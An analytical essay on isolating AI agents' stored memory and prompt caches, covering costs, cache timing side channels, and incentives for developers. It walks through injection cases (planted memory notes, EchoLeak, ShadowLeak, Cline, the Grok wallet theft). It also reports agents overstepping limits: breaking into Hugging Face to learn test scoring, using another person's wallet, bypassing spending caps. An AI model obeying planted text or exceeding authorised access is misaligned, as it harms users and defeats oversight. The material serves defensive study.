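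## What it costs to divide stored memory and cached computation

An agent keeps notes between sessions, and the company that runs its model keeps some of the model's intermediate results so that it can answer the next request sooner. Sharing either one saves work, but if notes are shared, an attacker can plant one that changes what the agent does later. Sharing intermediate results doesn't change the model's answers, but the speed of an answer can reveal what somebody else sent.

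### How a planted note reaches a later task

Usually, either an agent's model writes notes by calling a memory tool during a task, or the host has a model summarise the session afterwards. The host can then load a whole file of notes at the start of every session, or search for notes that resemble the new request and load only those.

Suppose the hostile review on the second shop's page tells the agent to remember that the user always buys from that shop and wants her receipts forwarded to a certain address. A check on the agent's actions may well allow this, because saving a shopping preference looks harmless. A month later, the user asks for a printer. The host retrieves the note because it concerns shopping, and the model reads it beside her real preferences. The hostile page is no longer open, and the note looks like something she said. This resembles the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill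 and colleagues found between agents, except that here the agent passes the attacker's text to itself.

Jing and colleagues cite an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which poisoned memory later helps the attacker steal data or take control. They warn that damage is much harder to undo when several agents share a memory. Someone has to find both the false note and everything the agents derived from it.

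### Dividing notes by user, project or source

| Division | What a planted note can still affect | What the agent can no longer recall |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Anything this user asks for later | What it learned while working for other people |
| By project | Later tasks in the same project | Facts the user gave in another project |
| By source | Later tasks that involve the same source | Anything it learned elsewhere, including comparisons |

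Dividing stored memory by user is the minimum, and it probably deprives agents of little useful information, because one person's notes seldom help another. But it doesn't protect the user whose agent read the review.

Some products divide memory by project. In 2025 OpenAI added a project-only memory setting to ChatGPT, and Anthropic gave each Claude project its own memory. The user sets these boundaries by purpose rather than by how trustworthy her sources are, so a laptop project would still mix notes from all three shops. The planted note would reach the printer errand only if she filed both under the same project. Other products pool more data, such as Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Drive and search history.

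Dividing memory by source gives the most protection but works badly for notes that combine sources. If the host files the note about the cheapest shop under all three shops, the agent cannot use it at a fourth. A coarser rule that keeps what the user said apart from what the agent read might give much of the same protection. The agent could then no longer mistake the planted note for the user's own preference, provided that the host, not the model, records where each note came from.

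### Tracking private facts across tasks

GAAP, the system that Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, keeps the user's data in one store and tracks what leaves it. It stores private facts, such as a passport number, under names that the user has confirmed, and uses each name as an information-flow label. When the agent is about to send a labelled fact to a new recipient, GAAP asks the user for permission and saves the answer for later tasks.

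GAAP also logs each disclosure. Suppose the agent gives an airline a user's passport number at check-in, and the user later asks it to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. Because the log shows that the airline has the number, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it might contain the number and checks whether the user has allowed the friend to see it.

In its developers' tests, GAAP blocked every attempt to steal data and lowered task success by up to 10%. That drop comes from tracking private data, and dividing a memory could lower success by more or less. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so untrusted text can still influence the agent's choices. For example, a note that falsely names the user's favourite shop would still mislead the agent. Like CaMeL, GAAP needs a description of what each tool does with data.

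### How to measure what divided memory loses

The figures for CaMeL and SPIDES give little evidence of what is lost by dividing notes, because they measure separation within a task. Researchers could measure this loss by giving simulated users several weeks of history across different projects and websites, then setting tasks that depend on that history. They would run each task four times: once with a shared store, once with a store divided by project, once with a store divided by source, and once with no store. They would then count the facts recalled, tasks completed and times the user had to repeat herself.

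The run without a store shows how much memory helps. If task completion were 70% without a store, 80% with a shared store and 78% with a divided one, dividing the store would remove a fifth of the benefit. Planting false notes in some of the histories would show how much protection the division provides.

A developer could measure how often people need a note from another project from real use, but not from invented histories. If one task in ten uses a stored note, and a quarter of those tasks need one from another project, dividing memory by project can harm at most 2.5% of tasks. The real loss would be smaller, since the user can sometimes repeat the fact.

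### Why a fast reply can reveal someone else's text

Before a model writes anything, it processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate values for each token, which OpenAI's documentation calls key-value states. In the models behind nearly all chat services, each token's values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts open with the same 5,000 tokens, the values for those tokens are the same in both. A server can keep them after the first prompt and skip computing them for the second.

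Cached computation can be reused only where a prompt matches an earlier one exactly, starting from the first token. In an example from *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), "The quick brown fox jumps" shares a reusable opening with "The quick brown fox runs" but not with "A quick brown fox jumps".

Reusing cached computation shortens the time to first token, which is how long the user waits for the answer to begin. If a server reuses work across customers, anyone can send a guessed prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This is a side channel, a leak through a by-product of the computation, such as its duration, rather than through its output. In the last step of Spectre, the attacker likewise identifies a secret by finding which value loads fastest. The prompt cache is a narrower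 leak, since the attacker has to guess the text before timing can confirm it.

### The audit of commercial services

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account, playing the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 times for entirely new prompts, and reported caching only if a difference that large had less than about a one in 100 million chance of arising without caching.

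The audit detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. At OpenAI, this was a model that converts text into numbers for search. OpenAI's chat model, like Anthropic's, shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. The audit missed caching at DeepSeek, whose responses confirmed that it had reused work, because the researchers found no difference in its response times.

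Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the leak in its search model. OpenAI states that it does not share prompt caches between organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says the same and adds that, on Anthropic's own service, each workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) also has separate caches.

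It is less clear how much an attacker could steal. Gu and colleagues could not extract a prompt word by word. One wrong token ruins every later guess, and each guess is itself cached, so repeating a measurement may detect only the attacker's own earlier attempt. Other researchers have done better in their own test settings. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks with average success rates of 89% to 99% that needed roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the time difference grows with the length of the shared opening and almost disappears when a server is busy.

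Gu and colleagues expect the attack to be easier when the attacker knows a prompt's template and has to guess only the private details. Agent hosts often build prompts this way, starting with instructions and tool descriptions that are identical for every user and then adding notes about the particular user. The provider usually treats the company behind a host as a single organisation, so separating caches by organisation does not separate the host's users from each other, and the host's developer may have to do so.

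### How much a divided cache slows replies

A developer can divide the cache by starting each user's prompt with a different identifier, as Pennas and colleagues did for comparison with their own system. No two users' prompts then begin the same way, so the server recomputes even the standard instructions for each user.

Chu and colleagues measured how much longer users waited for the first token than they would with a fully shared cache. Their system, SafeKV, shares only text it classifies as not private.

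| Model | Cache divided by user | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 2.3–8.9% longer | Not reported |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.3–38.9% longer | Not reported |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 50% longer | 12% longer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 118% longer | 34% longer |

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, report that the wait before an answer begins rises by roughly 45% for a model with 14 billion parameters under moderate load, and several-fold for smaller models as load increases. Only this initial wait gets longer, but recomputation also uses server capacity. In Chu and colleagues' tests, SafeKV processed 1.36 to 2.66 times as many tokens per second as a cache divided by user.

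All these researchers were promoting alternatives to full division. The cost of division depends heavily on the workload. Chu and colleagues found that every method performed about the same for single requests with little text in common. In one of their chat datasets, 31% of the text could be reused within a user's own requests and only 9% between users. In a set of standard prompts for many tasks, none could be reused within a user's requests and 63% could be reused between users. Gu and colleagues expected division by user to keep most of the benefit because strangers rarely send the same long opening. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary chat but not for users of the same agent host.

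For such a host, the simplest remedy is to share cached instructions between users and keep everything after them separate for each user. Chu and colleagues describe this as a widely adopted practice. It was slightly faster than SafeKV when every request began with the same instructions of about 8,192 tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) also describes tying cached work to the user whose request produced it, and reports that this need not prevent reuse between users. Little else in an agent's context is likely to be the same for two people, so a host that shares only the instructions should lose very little reuse.

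More selective systems try to recover the rest of the performance lost to isolation. SafeKV treats new text as private until a series of checks clears it. CacheSolidarity (Pennas et al.) restricts reuse of a prompt's opening once several users have reused it in a suspicious way, without analyzing what the text means. On average, it stayed within 5–10% of the performance of a fully shared cache.

SafeKV and CacheSolidarity each leave about 3–4% of prompts unprotected. SafeKV's checks can miss a sentence such as "I pick up insulin weekly", and CacheSolidarity can miss an attacker who guesses correctly on the first attempt. Pennas and colleagues recommend dividing the cache fully for anyone who needs complete security. Selective sharing can also waste computation, because in earlier schemes one sensitive token prevents reuse of everything after it. *CachePrune* (2026) proposes managing the cache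 token by token to avoid this.

A server can also keep sharing its cache and hide the time difference. Yan and Zhang's system counts how many different continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once there are too many, it delays the replies so that they take about as long as replies to new text, and the processor handles other requests in the meantime. Because the server controls when each reply leaves, this defense does not depend on denying the attacker a clock, as the coarser timers that failed in browsers did. Its remaining weakness is that it does not disguise the reply times for the first few guesses.

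Chrome closed a similar leak in its download cache with less overhead by dividing the cache by site. According to Chrome for Developers' *Gaining security and privacy by partitioning the cache*, this raised the miss rate by about 3.6% and the amount of data loaded from the network by around 4%, but changed the time until a page's first content appeared by only about 0.3%.

### What happens when a host splits one context into several

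Separating contexts by source can also reduce cache reuse within a single user's task. In one growing context, each model call repeats the previous call and adds a little, so nearly all of it is already cached. Separate contexts have less text in common, so less can be reused.

In November 2026, Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, $5 if the customer also wanted them cached for five minutes, and $0.20 to read them from the cache. Processing a token again therefore cost 20 times as much as reading it from the cache.

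Suppose the laptop errand uses 20,000 tokens of common material (instructions, tool descriptions and the user's notes) and three shop pages of 5,000 tokens each. The table covers only the input to the three calls that read the pages, and assumes the cache starts empty.

| Arrangement | Tokens processed | Tokens read from cache | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One context that grows by a page at a time | 35,000 | 55,000 | $0.186 |
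| Three contexts that reuse the common material | 35,000 | 40,000 | $0.168 |
| Three contexts that reuse nothing | 75,000 | 0 | $0.300 |

Splitting the context into three raises the cost by 61% if the host can't reuse any cached computation. If the three contexts begin with the same text, splitting slightly lowers the cost, because no call has to process the earlier shops' pages again. To get this saving, the host must put the shared text first and the shop's page last. Contexts with separate memories may load different notes, which should come after the instructions so that the server doesn't have to recompute the instructions too.

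Sharing this opening between one user's contexts should not weaken the separation between them. The stored values depend only on the text of the opening, so a hostile review that comes later can't alter them. The review also can't measure how long the server takes to reply.

Running the calls in parallel saves time but can lose the discount. Anthropic's server stores an opening only once it starts to respond, so three simultaneous calls would each process the shared opening from scratch. The host can avoid this by first sending the opening alone and requesting no output.

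If the host uses a smaller, cheaper model for quarantined work, that model cannot reuse the larger one's cached work, because each model has its own cache, according to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code. This hardly matters at current prices. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, half of what Opus 5.5 costs for cached input. Haiku could process all 75,000 tokens in the last row for less than a cent, though the host would still pay for a larger model to plan the errand, and the smaller model might misread pages more often.

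## What could lead agent developers to accept the cost

Harm alone evidently does not determine whether developers adopt isolation. When Google turned on Site Isolation, there was no publicly known case of anyone using Spectre to rob a browser user. By the end of 2026, a thief had used prompt injection to take about $200,000 from an agent's wallet, yet most general-purpose agents still seem to read all their sources in one context.

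### The conditions of 2018

Five conditions made Google's decision easier. Agents at the end of 2026 meet some of them.

| Condition | Browsers in 2018 | Agents at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The attack needs no software bug | Yes | Yes |
| No complete patch exists | Yes | Yes, but newer models resist more attacks |
| Cheaper fixes have failed | Yes | Often, but not always |
| Several vendors are exposed at once | Yes, and they learned of it together | Yes, but researchers disclose flaws one product at a time |
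| A stricter design is nearly finished | Yes, in Chrome | Only for narrow agents |

The first condition clearly holds. In Hossen's tests, the browser and the approval page worked as intended, and the attacker only had to write two sentences on another page that the agent read. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a similar attack on a real computer. The security firm Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in a customer's downloads folder. Programming agents look for instructions in files with this name, and this one told them to install malware. The researchers reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and concluded that neither company had a bug to fix.

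Some attacks on agents rely on ordinary bugs. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, because Claude's extension didn't check whether a click came from a person. Anthropic can fix that bug without adding isolation.

The second condition is less clearly met than it was for Spectre. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem". But an agent developer can reasonably expect the next model to resist more attacks, which is a reason to delay isolation.

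The evidence on fixes less demanding than isolation is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes one that failed. The ShadowLeak attack made ChatGPT's research agent add private data from a user's email to a web address and open it, which sent the data to the attacker. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses. In response, a researcher devised ZombieAgent, which supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit so that ChatGPT could spell out the data by opening them in order. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025.

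Microsoft had a similar problem with Copilot. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attackers bypassed them by telling Copilot to do everything twice.

These failures show gaps in particular filters, so others may still work. Hossen found a low-overhead check that did. Before the agent starts, the service it will use receives a list of the approvals that the user's task allows, and the service rejects any others. The check stopped all 70 attacks and allowed all 73 legitimate actions. It covers only actions that give someone access to an account, and each service has to add it. Still, results like this give developers a reason to keep looking for alternatives to separation.

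Many vendors are exposed, but this doesn't force them to act together. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set limits to lift spending caps. Companies spent six months preparing for Spectre together, whereas agent developers usually fix their own products as researchers report each flaw. The first developer to separate sources might therefore lose customers to rivals whose agents finish more tasks. Google took a similar risk by using more memory, but people are less likely to notice a tenth more memory use than an unfinished task.

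The last condition is the furthest from being met, and it probably matters most. Google could protect desktop users within five months of Spectre's disclosure because it had already done most of the work. Agent developers don't yet have a finished design for separating sources in a general assistant. CaMeL still needs someone to write its policies and tool descriptions, and SPIDES needs labels that websites do not provide.

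### What vendors did after cross-source attacks

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the first known prompt injection that could extract data from a widely used commercial assistant. Researchers at Aim Labs found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. It worked as follows:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. They were worded like an ordinary request to the employee, so Microsoft's injection classifier missed them.
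2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's program loaded the image automatically, through a Microsoft Teams service that it trusted, and this sent the details to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. It also began removing some links and images from outside content. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly let customers keep outside messages out of Copilot in certain contexts. That would be a simple form of separation by source, but they note that Copilot might then miss relevant information.

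Perplexity had more trouble fixing its Comet browser after the attack that began with a Reddit comment. It released a first fix two days after Chaikin and Sahib reported the problem, but they found it incomplete the next day. A later fix seemed to work, but tests after they had published showed that it did not fully stop such attacks. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of the team's recommendations in its browser, Atlas. These evidently did not solve the problem, since Roesner and Kohlbrenner could still steal data across origins in Atlas in early 2026.

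An attack on Cline, a programming agent, reached real users. Cline's developers used a second AI agent to sort bug reports posted on GitHub. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, this agent could run commands and edit files, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by posting a report. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account in which an attacker hid instructions in a report's title and so obtained the token used to publish new versions of Cline.

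On 17 February 2026 the attacker published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another agent, without asking the user. The release stayed available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the rest of the release was unchanged.

Cline revoked the token and, according to the security company Rescana, also changed how it proves its identity when it publishes. Both changes protect the publishing process, but neither keeps strangers' text away from an agent that can run commands. Keeping them apart would have sacrificed little functionality here, because an agent does not need to run commands to sort bug reports.

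The $200,000 theft happened in May 2026. Bankr is a service that trades cryptocurrency for people who write to its bot on the social network X. It creates a wallet for every account that deals with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message*, the attacker sent Grok's wallet a membership token that allowed larger transfers, then asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass the translation to Bankr. The message was an order to send him three billion tokens of a cryptocurrency, which Bankr carried out.

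Bankr then stopped its bot from acting on Grok's replies. The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* adds that 80% of the money was returned and that Bankr had used the same rule before but left it out of the bot's latest version. The rule is a form of separation by source, though it covers only one source. Bankr probably gave up very little by adopting it, since few customers would have needed Grok to give orders for them.

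| Case | What was lost | What the vendor changed | Did it separate sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft) | Nothing known | Fixed the flaw and filtered links and images | Only through a reported option |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Nothing known | Released fixes that proved incomplete | No sign of it |
| ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent (OpenAI) | Nothing reported | Restricted the addresses ChatGPT can open | No |
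| Cline | About 4,000 unwanted installations | Replaced its publishing credentials | No |
| Grok and Bankr | About $200,000, of which 80% came back | Ignored orders from Grok | Yes, for one source |

Several less serious cases ended with patches too. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) lists leaks in both companies' business agents. It classifies them as real incidents, but software wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence that anyone stole data. In September, Poireault's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (2026) reported new weaknesses in Salesforce's agents that exposed customer records. The company had patched these weaknesses earlier in the year. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack on the agent Manus, which warned its user about hostile code only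 after running it.

Vendors patch because they can block one route within days, and users lose almost nothing. When researchers find a flaw before criminals do, as they did with EchoLeak, a vendor has little reason to make its agent less useful. But the next attacker needs only a different route, as ZombieAgent's inventor showed.

### Incidents without hostile text

In some of the most serious agent incidents of 2026, no outsider had planted instructions for the agents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored.

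*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a smaller case from June. OpenAI had asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app. The model needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. When it could not get free ones, it used somebody's funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value.

Separation by source would not have prevented either incident, because the agents exceeded their limits while pursuing the tasks OpenAI had given them. Stricter limits on their network access and credentials might have helped.

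The aftermath shows that a developer will accept large costs after an incident. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of that month. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after another incident. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

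However, OpenAI could resume training once it had better safeguards, whereas customers' agents would finish fewer tasks for as long as they used separation. Responsibility was also clearer in OpenAI's case, because its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. After a prompt injection, a vendor can blame the attacker, the website that carried the text, or the user who approved the action.

### Restricted modes already on sale

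Some developers let customers give up some usefulness for more safety. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced one such option for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access to connected services where that access conflicts with its protections. In workplaces, administrators choose which apps remain available.

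Lockdown Mode is meant to stop private data from leaving ChatGPT, but it does not separate sources. ChatGPT can still read hostile text alongside private files, and that text can still make its answer wrong. The mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or restrict network access in Codex, and users with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

In *OpenAI Help*, Willison (2026) approves of this approach. Theft requires private data, untrusted text and a way to send the data out, and he thinks the last is the easiest to remove without making an assistant much less useful. He also likes that the restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement. But he points out that offering the mode implies that ChatGPT's normal settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

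Google also offered Site Isolation to company administrators about five months before making it Chrome's default. Those administrators tested the design that everyone would later receive, in a browser that kept nearly all of its functions.

OpenAI is unlikely to make Lockdown Mode the default. The mode turns off the agent, so making it the default would mean withdrawing the product, and the announcement describes it as "not necessary for most users". OpenAI also plans to remove each of the "Elevated Risk" labels it introduced at the same time once other safeguards have improved enough, which suggests that it doesn't intend to rely on Lockdown Mode more widely. If OpenAI published how many people use the mode and how often they turn it off for one chat, other developers could still use the data to estimate how much usefulness customers will give up for safety.

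### A default set by a large platform

A company with a dominant product can make the choice for everyone, as Google did in 2018 and may do again. Parker writes that an attacker who takes control of an unrestricted agent can, in effect, get around Site Isolation, so Google has an earlier investment to protect. Google has started to limit which sites Chrome's agent can act on, and it offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

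Unlike a research prototype, a default in Chrome could also give websites a reason to add the labels that SPIDES needs. Of the four routes considered here, this one seems most likely to produce separation on the open web.

It would not reach every agent, because office assistants and programming agents often run outside the browser. Google's current limits also still leave everything the agent reads in one context. Google would have to accept that its agent might finish fewer tasks than its rivals' agents. Parker gives no figures for how the new limits affect users' tasks.

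### Enterprise buyers and insurers

Companies have more reason than individuals to accept the drawbacks of separation. A company bears much of the loss itself if it leaks its customers' records, and it can restrict an agent to a few well-defined jobs. Some businesses may already get better protection, since the Reprompt attack worked on the consumer version of Copilot but not on the enterprise version, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

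Buyers also need a requirement they can check. An attack success rate depends on who designed the attacks, so a vendor can meet a target rate without being safe. A rule about how the agent is built is easier to verify. For example, a contract could bar any model call whose input includes an outside email from sending messages or running commands. The same rule, extended to bug reports, would have prevented the reported attack on Cline.

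Insurers could encourage such rules by charging less for agents that follow them. To set a fair discount, they would need to know how often injection causes losses and how much separation reduces them, but there are few claims to learn from. Some insurers may decline to cover the risk instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI under general liability policies. A company without this cover has more reason to be careful, but it gets no discount for choosing a safer design.

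### European law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective agent can therefore claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it too difficult for the claimant to prove. If a defect and an attacker both contributed to the harm, the attacker's role doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

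The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make prompt injection expensive for developers, because courts must consider cybersecurity when they decide whether a product is defective. A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it sold the product, but that defence would be hard to use for an attack that researchers have discussed publicly since 2022.

However, the directive covers few of the losses that injection usually causes. Individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use for work. Companies cannot claim, and neither a loss of privacy nor a purely financial loss is enough on its own. A family might have a claim if an injected agent deleted its photographs, but a company whose files leaked through an attack like EchoLeak would not. The theft from Grok's wallet probably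 would not count either.

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, regulates manufacturers' security practices. As adopted in 2024, it requires products to have secure default settings and a limited attack surface from December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It classes browsers as important products, which face stricter checks. Agents that run entirely as online services may fall outside it.

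The Act does not require separation by source, and a developer could argue that a well-trained model and a classifier are adequate. The Act's reporting duty may have more effect at first. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. The Act's definition of a vulnerability is broad and probably includes susceptibility to injection. Regulators could then learn about exploited vulnerabilities that vendors would otherwise fix quietly, though the public might not.

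### Falling token prices

Cheaper tokens would weaken one objection to separation. In the earlier calculation, cutting the token price to a tenth reduced the extra cost per finished task from $0.95 to $0.30. Most of that $0.30 was the user's time, and the separated agent still finished fewer tasks.

Lower prices also favor alternatives to separation, such as having a second model review each action, which lets the main model keep everything in one context. Developers may therefore spend the savings on more checks. Cheaper agents would probably also handle more errands and so give criminals more targets, but this would strengthen the case for separation only if developers could see the resulting losses.

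### Why one event may not be enough

Agents may never have an equivalent of Spectre, because the losses are scattered and often hard to explain. Two weeks after the Grok theft, an attacker got into 14 other Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of one security company suspected prompt injection, while a victim thought the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys some other way. Bankr promised to repay everyone. If injection was the cause, other developers might still learn nothing from the theft.

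Attackers can also hide what happened. ShadowLeak sent data directly from OpenAI's servers, where a customer's own security software could not detect it. In EchoLeak, the attacker told Copilot not to mention the email, so an employee would have noticed at most a broken image. Forever Security never established how the hostile file reached its customer's computer.

People also keep using agents with known security problems. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw between November 2025 and May 2026, 5 of them critical, and researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons for it in February. By May it had still become the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. Many of these vulnerabilities did not involve mixing sources, but OpenClaw's popularity suggests that a series of moderate security failures does not drive users away.

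Attacks are likely to become more common. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In a survey that TechRadar cites, 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. Even so, many small thefts spread across different services would put less pressure on any one developer than a single large theft.

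A large event is possible, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a scenario in which a popular add-on or shared memory contains a hidden instruction. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates it in many agents at once, and those with enough access delete files and backups. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to August 2026, but researchers had demonstrated its individual steps.

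He also calculates how such an instruction might spread between two types of agent. In his example, each round of infection produces 1.092 times as many new infections as the last, so the attack keeps growing. Isolating agents from outside messages and limiting what they store reduces the figure to 0.381, and the attack dies out. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that one developer's isolation can protect other developers' users, a benefit the first developer has little reason to take into account.

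An attack on that scale would be hard to ignore or blame on individual users. But if it happened before anyone had a workable design for general assistants, developers would probably turn features off, as Lockdown Mode does, or pause, as OpenAI did. They would be more likely to adopt separation if someone had already built it into a widely used agent and measured how many tasks it stopped real users from completing.
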